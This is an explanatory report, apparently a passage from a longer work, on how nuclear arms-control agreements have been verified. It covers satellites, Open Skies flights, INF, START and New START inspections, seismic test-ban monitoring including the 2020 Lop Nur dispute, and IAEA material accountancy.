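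The other is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on its verification rules, explains that no party may "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere" with another's national technical means. Some governments opposed recognising such means because they expected the few states with advanced technology to use them selectively. The compromise added a reference to state sovereignty and let parties protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. The treaty is not yet in force, but its negotiators accepted a multilateral non-interference clause.

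The database may classify these provisions differently. The CFE Treaty divided its parties into two groups, roughly NATO and the former Warsaw Pact, so a coder could have treated it as a bargain between two sides. That wouldn't explain the test-ban treaty, which the database probably includes, since the Alva Myrdal Centre hosts a copy of the text. Such clauses are not exclusively bilateral, but most are, which makes sense when few states have good satellites of their own.

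### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, gave states without satellites access to aerial observation. Its flights need the host's permission but put nobody on the ground, so the treaty falls between satellite monitoring and on-site inspection.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, each party has a quota of observation flights it must accept and another of flights it may carry out. The United States had to accept up to 42 a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. The observing state gives at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival and then submits a flight plan. The host can restrict a flight for safety reasons but not simply because a base is secret.

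The treaty limits the sensors as well. Ordinary cameras may have a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, which is enough to recognise types of vehicle but doesn't show small technical details. The parties jointly certify the aircraft and sensors, and officials from the observed state fly on board. The observed state receives a copy of the images, and other members can buy one. This gives small states images they could not otherwise get, and makes it difficult to claim that an image is forged. A government using its own satellite photographs cannot show them to others as evidence without revealing its capabilities.

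The notice period is a weakness because it gives a host several days to move or cover equipment. Watson (2020), in a paper for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, argued that Europe's conventional arms agreements, including Open Skies, had become less effective because their rules had not kept up with technology and their members disagreed over implementation. The United States left Open Skies after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia then left after failing to get assurances that the remaining members would not pass images to the United States.

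### Inspections without inspectors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, written before New START expired, proposes "cooperative technical means", a return to satellite verification with more help from the state being watched. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits on launchers and warheads and resume exchanging data and notifications, but neither would have to admit inspectors.

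Under the proposal, each side would open selected silo doors as a satellite passed overhead, so that the other could check for missiles inside. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry unique markings or codes readable from space, which would help analysts avoid counting the same one twice. Analysts would also use radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, to look for unexplained traffic around weapons stores.

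For warheads, the simplest option is a counting rule like those in SALT II. New START already counted each bomber as one warhead, whatever it carried. Alternatively, at an agreed time, the host could uncover a missile's re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere, so that a satellite could photograph them. The Federation acknowledges that the images could not show whether a re-entry vehicle contained a nuclear warhead or was a decoy, but argues that they would still set a verifiable upper limit on the number of warheads.

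This is right for a single missile at the moment of the photograph. If three re-entry vehicles are visible and one is a dummy, the missile has two warheads, so the count is too high rather than too low. But the limit holds only until the payload changes. A state with spare warheads in storage could add them after the satellite passed, and it could show its most lightly loaded missiles if it could choose which ones to uncover. The proposal would work better if the watching side picked the missiles at short notice, though the host would probably object to exposing them on demand.

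The Federation argues that such an agreement would be easier to negotiate than one with inspections and would make a large secret build-up much harder, though it doesn't claim that satellites would remove all uncertainty. It considers large-scale silo construction almost impossible to hide today. This is convincing, because digging hundreds of silos would take long enough for satellites to photograph the work many times.

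### What remote means miss

Mobile missiles were hard to monitor remotely from the start. A protocol to SALT II banned their deployment, but only until the end of 1981. The Soviet Union also promised not to produce the SS-16 missile or its third stage. The SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile that the treaty did not limit, used the same first two stages, so a photograph of a launcher might not show which missile it carried.

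Cruise missiles are harder still to verify, because they are small enough to fit in a truck or a torpedo tube, and their range depends partly on how much fuel they carry. SALT II treated every missile of a type as long-range if one had flown 600 kilometres in a test. This approach fails if a state never tests the missile to its full range, or tests it where no one else is monitoring.

A roof can hide an activity from an ordinary camera, but some activities produce signals that cross borders. An underground nuclear explosion, for example, shakes distant seismometers. Much weapons work produces no such distinctive signal. Coe and Vaynman contrast producing nuclear material, which takes time and needs a few large plants, with turning that material into a weapon, which is quick and small in scale. Building the weapon could take place at many military bases and is easy to pass off as testing conventional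 explosives.

Satellite images of a weapon may not show how a state intends to use it. American satellites could photograph the Soviet Tu-22M bomber, known in the West as the Backfire, but the two governments disagreed about whether it could reach the United States. The answer depended partly on whether the Soviet Union would refuel it in flight. In June 1979 Leonid Brezhnev gave Jimmy Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental range, by refuelling or any other means, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. Satellites could help check the number of bombers, but the United States had to rely largely on Brezhnev's word about their intended use.

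## What did inspectors do at American, Soviet and Russian military sites?

Inspectors at these sites mostly counted missiles, launchers and warheads, and compared the totals with a list the host had already provided. They also watched the host destroy weapons, and for two decades a small group of Americans lived beside a Russian missile factory to monitor what came out of it. The inspections established how many warheads a particular missile carried, whereas SALT II had relied on an assumed number.

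### One visit under New START

New START came into force on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to *New START ABA*, the US State Department's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, the United States had to give Russia at least 32 hours' notice that an inspection team was coming, but it didn't have to name the missile base the team would check. Russia already had a list of possible inspectors and could object to anyone on it.

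The team landed at an agreed point of entry, either Moscow or Ulan-Ude in Siberia. Within four hours, its leader told the Russian escort in person which site the team would inspect. Russia then had to stop any missile or launcher from leaving the site before the inspectors arrived.

At the base, the hosts gave a briefing and a list showing how many warheads each missile carried. The team chose a missile only after that, so Russia had to commit to a figure for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would look at. If the team had chosen first, Russia could have told the truth about that missile and lied about the rest.

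The Russian crew then exposed the front end of the missile, with a cover over each re-entry vehicle that hid its design, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. If the hosts said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a neutron detector.

Afterwards both team leaders signed a report of what the inspectors had seen, including anything ambiguous. The inspectors did not rule on compliance. Their governments could raise any problem in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which first met in April 2011 and had to meet at least twice a year, according to the official *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

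### What ten missiles a year can show

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, according to the official tally in *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed weapons. By October of the treaty's second year, the United States had made 14 inspections and Russia 12.

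The two sides seem to have used their full quotas. Together they could make 36 inspections a year, or 252 in seven years, which is the total the Arms Control Association gives as of February 2018. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* cites State Department figures of 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications of movements and other changes by early 2021. That is almost six notifications a day and about 66 for every inspection, so most of the information the parties exchanged came from their own reports.

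The warhead checks were a small sample. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, each side could pick one missile or three bombers at random, ten times a year, from a force of several hundred. Suppose there are *N* missiles, *d* of them carry too many warheads, and inspectors check *n* different missiles chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is

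$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-d}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose *n* missiles from the whole force, and the top is the number of ways to choose *n* missiles that all comply.

If 4 of 20 missiles are overloaded and inspectors check one at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding an overloaded one. Over ten visits, each with a fresh random choice, the chance of missing every time is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so the chance of catching at least one is about 89 per cent. If one team could check ten different missiles in a single visit, that chance would rise to about 96 per cent, because the team would not check any missile twice.

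The inspection quota was weak against small violations but very strong against large ones. Suppose a state has 400 missiles and puts two extra warheads on each of 20 of them. Ten random checks a year have a 40 per cent chance of finding an overloaded missile in the first year and about a 79 per cent chance over three years. The state gains 40 warheads, less than 3 per cent of the treaty limit. If it instead overloads 200 missiles and gains 400 warheads, ten checks have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding a violation. The quota therefore fits the usual standard of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

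These figures all assume that the host can't correct a violation between learning which base the inspectors have chosen and opening the missile. That assumption could be wrong, although removing warheads takes a crew, special vehicles and time, and a satellite might detect the work. Inspectors also couldn't check a submarine that was at sea.

Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon in the New START negotiations, told the US Senate in 2010 that the treaty's inspections would also deter cheating (*Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

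### The first inspections, under the INF Treaty

American and Soviet inspectors had begun visiting each other's missile sites in 1988 under the INF Treaty. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so inspectors had to confirm that existing missiles were gone and that no new ones appeared. It provided for five kinds of inspection:

- Baseline inspections, in the summer of 1988, checked the two sides' opening declarations.
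- Elimination inspections let the other side watch as crews burned, exploded or crushed the missiles and cut up the launchers.
- Close-out inspections confirmed that a base or factory had stopped all work with banned missiles.
- Short-notice inspections checked declared and former sites. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five.
- Portal monitoring covered one factory in each country.

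The short-notice quotas allowed each side a total of 185 visits. These visits moved faster than New START's. Inspectors gave only 16 hours' notice before arriving, and once they named a site, the host had nine hours to get them there.

By June 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could first remove and keep the warhead's nuclear device and the guidance system, so inspectors who watched a missile being destroyed learned nothing about what its nose cone had contained.

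The inspections continued until the end of May 2001, ten years after the last declared missile was eliminated. The treaty had no end date and stayed in force for another 18 years without inspections, including during the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

### Votkinsk and Magna

The Soviet factory was at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, although they were not interchangeable. The SS-20 was also shorter, so the factory could in principle have shipped one inside an SS-25 canister.

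Up to 30 American monitors watched the gate. They could measure any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and look inside it. When a canister came out, they X-rayed part of the missile to check the dimensions of its second stage, where the two types differed. Eight times a year, they could also ask the Soviet side to open a canister so they could look at the missile directly. The X-ray machine caused a dispute in March 1990, when the factory sent out missiles without letting the Americans scan them. The two governments settled it by agreeing on more detailed operating rules.

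Soviet monitors had the same rights at Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty banned. They had less to inspect and so learned less than the American monitors did, because the United States had no permitted missile that resembled a banned one as closely as the SS-25 resembled the SS-20.

Under START I, American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk after the INF inspections ended, now to count mobile intercontinental missiles as they joined the force. The Congressional Research Service describes a fence around the whole plant and a single gate for large vehicles, with scales and other measuring equipment. One American inspector called the job "very monotonous" and said months could go by without a missile to inspect.

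Counting missiles at the gate was valuable while the Soviet Union was building dozens a year. By 2010, after 15 years of watching missiles enter and leave the force, the United States was much more certain of the total. Russia was then adding fewer than ten missiles a year, so a full team of 30 inspectors would have spent more than three years of staff time on each new one.

New START dropped portal monitoring. Instead, Russia had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory. The *New START ABA* explains that this gave American satellites a chance to confirm the departure. The change was reasonable given the low production rate, but notice was weaker than portal monitoring because satellites might miss a departure that Russia hadn't announced.

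### What START I added

START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, had to verify reductions in weapons that both sides were keeping. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts nine types of inspection under the treaty, plus exhibitions at which one side showed the other a new or converted weapon.

| START I inspection | What it checked |
|---|---|
| Baseline data | The numbers and types in the first declaration |
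| Data update | Later changes at declared sites |
| New facility | The figures for a newly declared site |
| Suspect site | Whether certain factories were secretly assembling mobile missiles |
| Re-entry vehicle | Whether a missile carried more warheads than its assigned number |
| Post-exercise dispersal | Whether the right number of mobile missiles belonged to a base after an exercise |
| Conversion or elimination | Whether a weapon had been destroyed or altered as agreed |
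| Close-out | Whether a site had stopped all treaty-limited work |
| Formerly declared facility | Whether a closed site was back in use |

The treaty also clarified SALT II's vague rule on telemetry. With few exceptions, neither side could encrypt its test data, and each had to give the other side its recordings and enough explanation to interpret them. New START reduced this to exchanging telemetry from an equal number of launches, at most five a year. The *New START ABA* says that the receiving side had 180 days to report an incomplete or unreadable recording, and the other side then had 60 days to respond.

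START I counted warheads by assumption, as SALT II had. It assigned a number to each type of missile, and inspectors checked that individual missiles did not carry more. This could produce totals far above the number of warheads deployed. In July 2009 the United States had over 5,900 warheads under START I's rules, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, while the Pentagon put its deployed force below 2,200. New START counted the re-entry vehicles on each missile. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count there, and the treaty kept a fixed figure for bombers.

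New START also made it easier to remove weapons from the total, which later led to a dispute. START I had required a state to destroy a silo by explosion or deep excavation, but New START also let it fill the silo with gravel or devise and demonstrate its own method. The Congressional Research Service notes that the other side had no right to reject that method. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia complained in February 2018 about how the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers. Russia said its inspectors could not confirm that the changes were permanent. Inspecting a converted launch tube could not settle a disagreement about what counted as conversion.

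The CFE Treaty applied similar methods to tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters across Europe. The number of inspections each state had to accept depended on how many units and sites it had declared, and it could not refuse a visit to a declared site. Inspectors could also ask to search an area outside the declared sites, but the host could refuse. Inspectors carried out several thousand visits and confirmed the destruction of more than 50,000 weapons. Russia suspended its participation and stopped accepting inspections in 2007, and formally left the treaty in 2023.

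### Checking a warhead without learning its design

None of these treaties let inspectors confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead. New START inspectors counted covered shapes, and their neutron detectors could only support a claim that an object was *not* nuclear. An agreement that limited stored warheads or required dismantling them would need a test that could confirm an object was a warhead.

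Detecting a warhead at close range is fairly easy. In the Black Sea Experiment of 1989, American scientists placed a gamma-ray detector on a missile launch tube aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* and identified nuclear material inside. The difficulty is that the same measurement can reveal how much material there is and how the designers arranged it.

An *information barrier* is a device that takes such a measurement, analyses it internally and displays only yes or no, usually as a green or red light. One version checks general attributes, such as whether an object contains more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium. Another compares the object with a reference warhead, called a template. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arms Control Agreements, Demonstrations & Experiments* lists two of the main programmes that worked on information barriers, the Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway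 Initiative.

In the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to place weapons material under international monitoring without revealing weapon designs. Related American work led to a demonstration for Russian specialists at Los Alamos in 2000. A device tested a real plutonium weapon component for six attributes, including the plutonium's isotopic make-up and mass, and displayed only whether the component passed. In the UK–Norway Initiative, the two countries built an information barrier and rehearsed a dismantlement in Norway in 2009, using a cobalt source instead of a warhead. The exercise suggested that a state without nuclear weapons could help verify dismantlement without learning how to make a weapon.

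Neither programme fully solved the problem of getting both sides to trust the inspection device. The host worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose which to use and which to take home and dismantle. They can't take home the one they used, because it may still hold secret data.

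Physicists at Princeton have tried to avoid storing the secret. They shine neutrons through the object onto a set of detectors. If the reference warhead would add *T* counts to a detector, the host secretly preloads that detector with *M* − *T* counts, where *M* is the same for every detector. An identical object brings every detector to about *M*, so the inspectors see a uniform image and learn nothing about the design, while a different object leaves a visible pattern. In a 2016 test, the method distinguished arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes, which falls far short of inspecting a weapon. Any template method also needs a genuine reference warhead. Inspectors could take one from a randomly chosen deployed missile, because the host has little reason to keep a fake warhead there.

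### How the visits ended

The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. They kept exchanging data and notifications, and in February 2021 they extended New START for five years, but they never resumed inspections. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, complaining that its own did not have equal access to the United States. It then called off a November meeting of the consultative commission in Egypt, the Arms Control Association reported.

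In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation of New START for refusing inspections, but judged that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Russia suspended its participation the next month and had stopped sending notifications by March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. From 1 June the United States withheld its own notifications and telemetry, according to *US Will No Longer Alert Russia to Any Missile Changes* (2023).

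Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits anyway. In January 2025, the State Department (2025) reported that it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024. American satellites were still working, so this loss of confidence gives a rough idea of what the treaty's other sources of information had contributed. The United States had remained confident for nearly three years after the last inspection, and became less so after the data and notifications had stopped too, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the absence of inspectors alone.

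New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal in which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. By October the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, found no limits, tacit understandings or negotiations between the two countries. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Donald Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep the central limits for the time being, and that his government wanted a new agreement that included China.

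Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*.

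The United States and Russia still maintain some Cold War arrangements, including an agreement to notify each other before missile launches and a round-the-clock centre in each country for urgent messages, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The Council also suggests that all three countries could voluntarily stay below New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, though without a formal verification system.

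## Could instruments replace inspectors under a nuclear test ban?

Instruments can replace inspectors for detecting all but very small underground nuclear explosions, but they often can't prove that a suspicious event was nuclear. Governments have argued about this since the late 1950s.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A seismograph records movements of the ground. Explosions and earthquakes both send two main kinds of wave through rock: fast compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, and slower shear waves, which shake it from side to side. The delay between them gives the distance to the source. If the two kinds travel at speeds $v_p$ and $v_s$, and the shear waves arrive a time Δ*t* later, the distance is

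$$d = \Delta t\,\frac{v_p v_s}{v_p - v_s}$$

Seismic P waves typically travel at 8 kilometres a second and S waves at 4.5, so if the S waves reach a station 70 seconds after the P waves, the source is 720 kilometres away. Analysts can locate the source by combining its distances from three or more stations.

Telling whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake is harder. An explosion pushes on the rock in every direction, which produces mostly compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. Analysts therefore compare the strength of the two kinds of wave. They also estimate depth, since many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone could place a bomb. But some earthquakes produce signals that look like those of explosions, and small events are the hardest to classify because few stations record them clearly.

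There were few good seismic stations in the early 1960s. In 1962 Jerome Wiesner, John F. Kennedy's science adviser, told the president that automatic stations would not remove the need for inspections, because scientists knew so little about Soviet earthquakes. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US State Department account, records this advice and much of the quarrel that followed.

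### Three inspections or seven

In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted 20, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists endorsed sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". Nikita Khrushchev welcomed the idea, but Kennedy replied that verification would take far more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned.

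Khrushchev offered inspections again on 19 December 1962, believing he was accepting an American proposal. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy foreign minister in two informal conversations without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away thinking that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it.

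In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than two or three. Khrushchev withdrew even that offer when the final talks opened in July. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

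Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that the numbers three and seven both reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of unexplained events mattered more than the gap between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose that instruments leave 50 unexplained events a year, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose at random which to visit. Three visits have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If better instruments cut the list to ten events, the chances rise to 30 and 70 per cent. Three inspections with good seismographs would therefore be more likely to find the test than seven with poor ones. These numbers are invented, and real inspectors would start with the most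 suspicious events. Still, Kennedy and Khrushchev might have got further by bargaining over seismic stations and inspections together.

Testing continued underground. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons but did not enter into force until 1990. In the meantime, the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about 300 more tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from SWP, a German foreign-policy institute.

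### The argument about muffling

An explosion in a large underground cavity passes less of its energy into the surrounding rock, so it looks smaller on a seismograph. Because of this effect, called *decoupling*, opponents of a comprehensive ban could argue that the Soviet Union might test in secret, whatever the seismographs recorded.

The muffling effect is real, but Daley notes that how much it mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a test ban tended to assume that everything would go well for the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the operation and the consequences of being caught. A state planning such a test can't be sure beforehand how well the muffling will work. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2012 that this uncertainty "would present a difficult technical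 challenge" (cited in Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

Better seismographs can't settle this argument completely, because a muffled explosion somewhat larger than the smallest they can detect might still escape them. But each improvement reduces the size of the test that a state can hope to hide, and so what it can learn by cheating. The small doubt that remains still matters militarily, since the same National Academies report judged that explosions below 100 tons of TNT equivalent could help a weapons programme, for example with safety tests.

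### Two decades of joint trials

Seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries kept working together after politicians had given up on a full test ban. In 1976, their Group of Scientific Experts began meeting at the Geneva disarmament conference to design and test an international system for exchanging seismic data.

The group ran three large trials. In the first, in 1984, participating countries exchanged measurements their analysts had read off the recordings. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the digital recordings, so that analysts elsewhere could check the measurements. The third began in 1995 and operated much like a permanent network, with stations sending data to a prototype international centre in the United States.

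When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, they could draw on a system that specialists from many of their own countries had already tested. Daley takes the group's work as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement, though he adds that the work took two decades and had the support of existing arms-control institutions. The group also had the advantage of being able to practise on thousands of earthquakes a year, without anyone having to reveal a weapon.

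### What the network can detect

The 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, of four kinds:

| Kind of facility | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
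| Radionuclide | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

By February 2026, 307 monitoring facilities were certified and operating, according to the treaty's organisation in Vienna (CTBTO, 2026). The negotiators wanted a system that could detect an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT anywhere in the world. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant in November 2026 that the system can now detect one of about 500 tons, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

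At known test sites, seismographs can detect smaller explosions than the global figure suggests, because analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions. Liang cites a 2020 report in which two specialists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, say this technique may detect explosions as small as a few tons or less.

North Korea provided the best practical test. The network detected all six of its declared nuclear explosions between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was probably smaller than 1,000 tons of TNT. About two weeks after the first explosion, a station in Canada picked up radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. Seismic stations clearly recorded a larger explosion in 2009, but the radionuclide stations found nothing, presumably because the gas stayed underground.

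North Korea had announced the 2009 test, so nobody seriously doubted that it was nuclear. If the country had instead claimed to have blown up a large stock of conventional explosives, the seismic data could not have disproved the claim, because a chemical explosion produces much the same waves as a nuclear one of equal size.

The network also depends on the states it monitors, because they operate the stations on their own territory. Russia hosts 32 facilities and has kept sending data since it withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States has accused China of blocking the organisation's access to its seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM. A gap in the data is a warning sign. Stations in neighbouring countries can partly fill it, but they are less sensitive to small events because they are farther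 away.

### What inspectors would add

Inspectors would look for evidence that an explosion was nuclear. They could sample soil, air and gas from the ground for radioactive products, and set up their own seismographs to record the small aftershocks that follow an underground explosion. They could also fly over the area and, with the treaty organisation's approval, drill into the suspected site.

Any party could request an inspection, using data from the network, its own national technical means, or both. The organisation's 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour. Under this "green light" rule, the state facing inspection could block it by persuading 22 members to vote no, abstain or stay away. The rule would reverse after the team's early progress report, when the inspection would continue unless a majority of the council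 voted to stop it.

The inspection area could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and measure no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. Inspectors would need good seismic data to place this area correctly and to narrow the search within it, since it is far too large to search on foot otherwise. They would also have to arrive quickly, because the radioactive gases they would look for decay. Half of any xenon-133 decays in about five days, and half of any argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the rock, decays in 35 days.

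No state can request such an inspection until the treaty enters into force, so for now inspectors can only rehearse. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in an exercise in Namibia, the first of its kind since 2014. Some acted as inspectors and others as the inspected state, and the two sides negotiated over access. Floyd described inspection as the last resort, after the parties have tried consultation and clarification. He expects the network to become more sensitive but said it would never detect explosions with yields close to zero, because it was not designed to.

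### The dispute over Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its tests. Floyd replied the same day, in a statement published by the CTBTO, that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test.

Eleven days later the State Department released more details. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at China's Lop Nur test site, about 720 kilometres away. For comparison, the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) lists ten known tests there in the 1990s with magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5. Floyd now said that the network had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that the data alone could not show what caused them. This didn't strictly contradict his first statement,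 but it left open a possibility that the first had seemed to rule out.

Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official who presented the details, said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, said the balance of compressional and shear waves was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event was still possible. China called the accusation groundless. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, found no sign of a test in satellite images.

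SWP goes further than NORSAR, interpreting the first signal as an explosion in a cavity and the second as the cavity collapsing. American officials estimated from the seismic data that the explosion was equivalent to about 10 tons of TNT. SWP multiplies this by 20 to 40 to allow for muffling, which gives 200 to 400 tons, and concludes that an explosion that large was probably nuclear. The argument is partly circular, because the high figure depends on assuming that China muffled the explosion. Floyd's published coordinates for the two events are also about 59 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single cavity, although location errors can be large for such weak signals. SWP accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

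A visit soon after the event might have settled the matter, but the treaty would not have guaranteed one even if it had been in force. Someone would have had to notice the signal and request an inspection while the gases were still detectable, but Yeaw attributed his conclusion to more recent analysis. If the published coordinates were right, a single inspection area also could not have included both points.

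### Treaty status and the threat of new tests

By November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to Kommersant. It enters into force only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. The treaty's inspections might reduce those doubts, but they can't begin unless the United States ratifies.

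Donald Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary soon played this down. In the most recent American experiment, on 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In November Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat, said that Russia would respond proportionately if others tested (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*).

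States could allow visits to their test sites before the treaty enters into force. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) recommends such voluntary measures, which the association and others first proposed in 2005. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

### A new group of experts

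A second attempt at joint technical work ahead of a treaty, this time on verifying nuclear disarmament, is due to begin in January 2027. UN member states voted 170 to 2, with two abstentions, to create the Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification. The resolution, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), provides for 21 members serving in a personal capacity. They will hold four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna by September 2029 and try to reach consensus.

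Eight weeks of meetings is very little compared with the two decades the seismologists had, and the resolution's basic terms don't include a network or trials. Trials would also be harder to run, because only a nuclear-armed state can supply real warheads.

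## How do international inspectorates combine visits, instruments and declarations?

International inspectorates get a declaration from each state, send inspectors to check it, and leave instruments behind so they don't have to repeat the whole check every few weeks. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, have sent inspectors for decades. The test-ban organisation has instruments but can't yet send inspectors.

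### Balancing the nuclear books

The IAEA starts with *nuclear material accountancy*, which is stocktaking for uranium and plutonium. Each state reports how much material it holds and every transfer in or out. About once a year, the operator of a facility measures everything on the premises and works out

$$\text{MUF} = B + R - S - E$$

*B* is the stock at the start of the period, *R* is what the facility received or produced, *S* is what it shipped or used up, and *E* is the stock the operator measures at the end. MUF, or "material unaccounted for", is almost never exactly zero, because scales and laboratory analyses have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes.

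The agency uses a "significant quantity" to decide how large a gap matters. This is roughly the amount a state would need for a first nuclear weapon, allowing for waste: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope). The agency has traditionally aimed to detect a loss of this size within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

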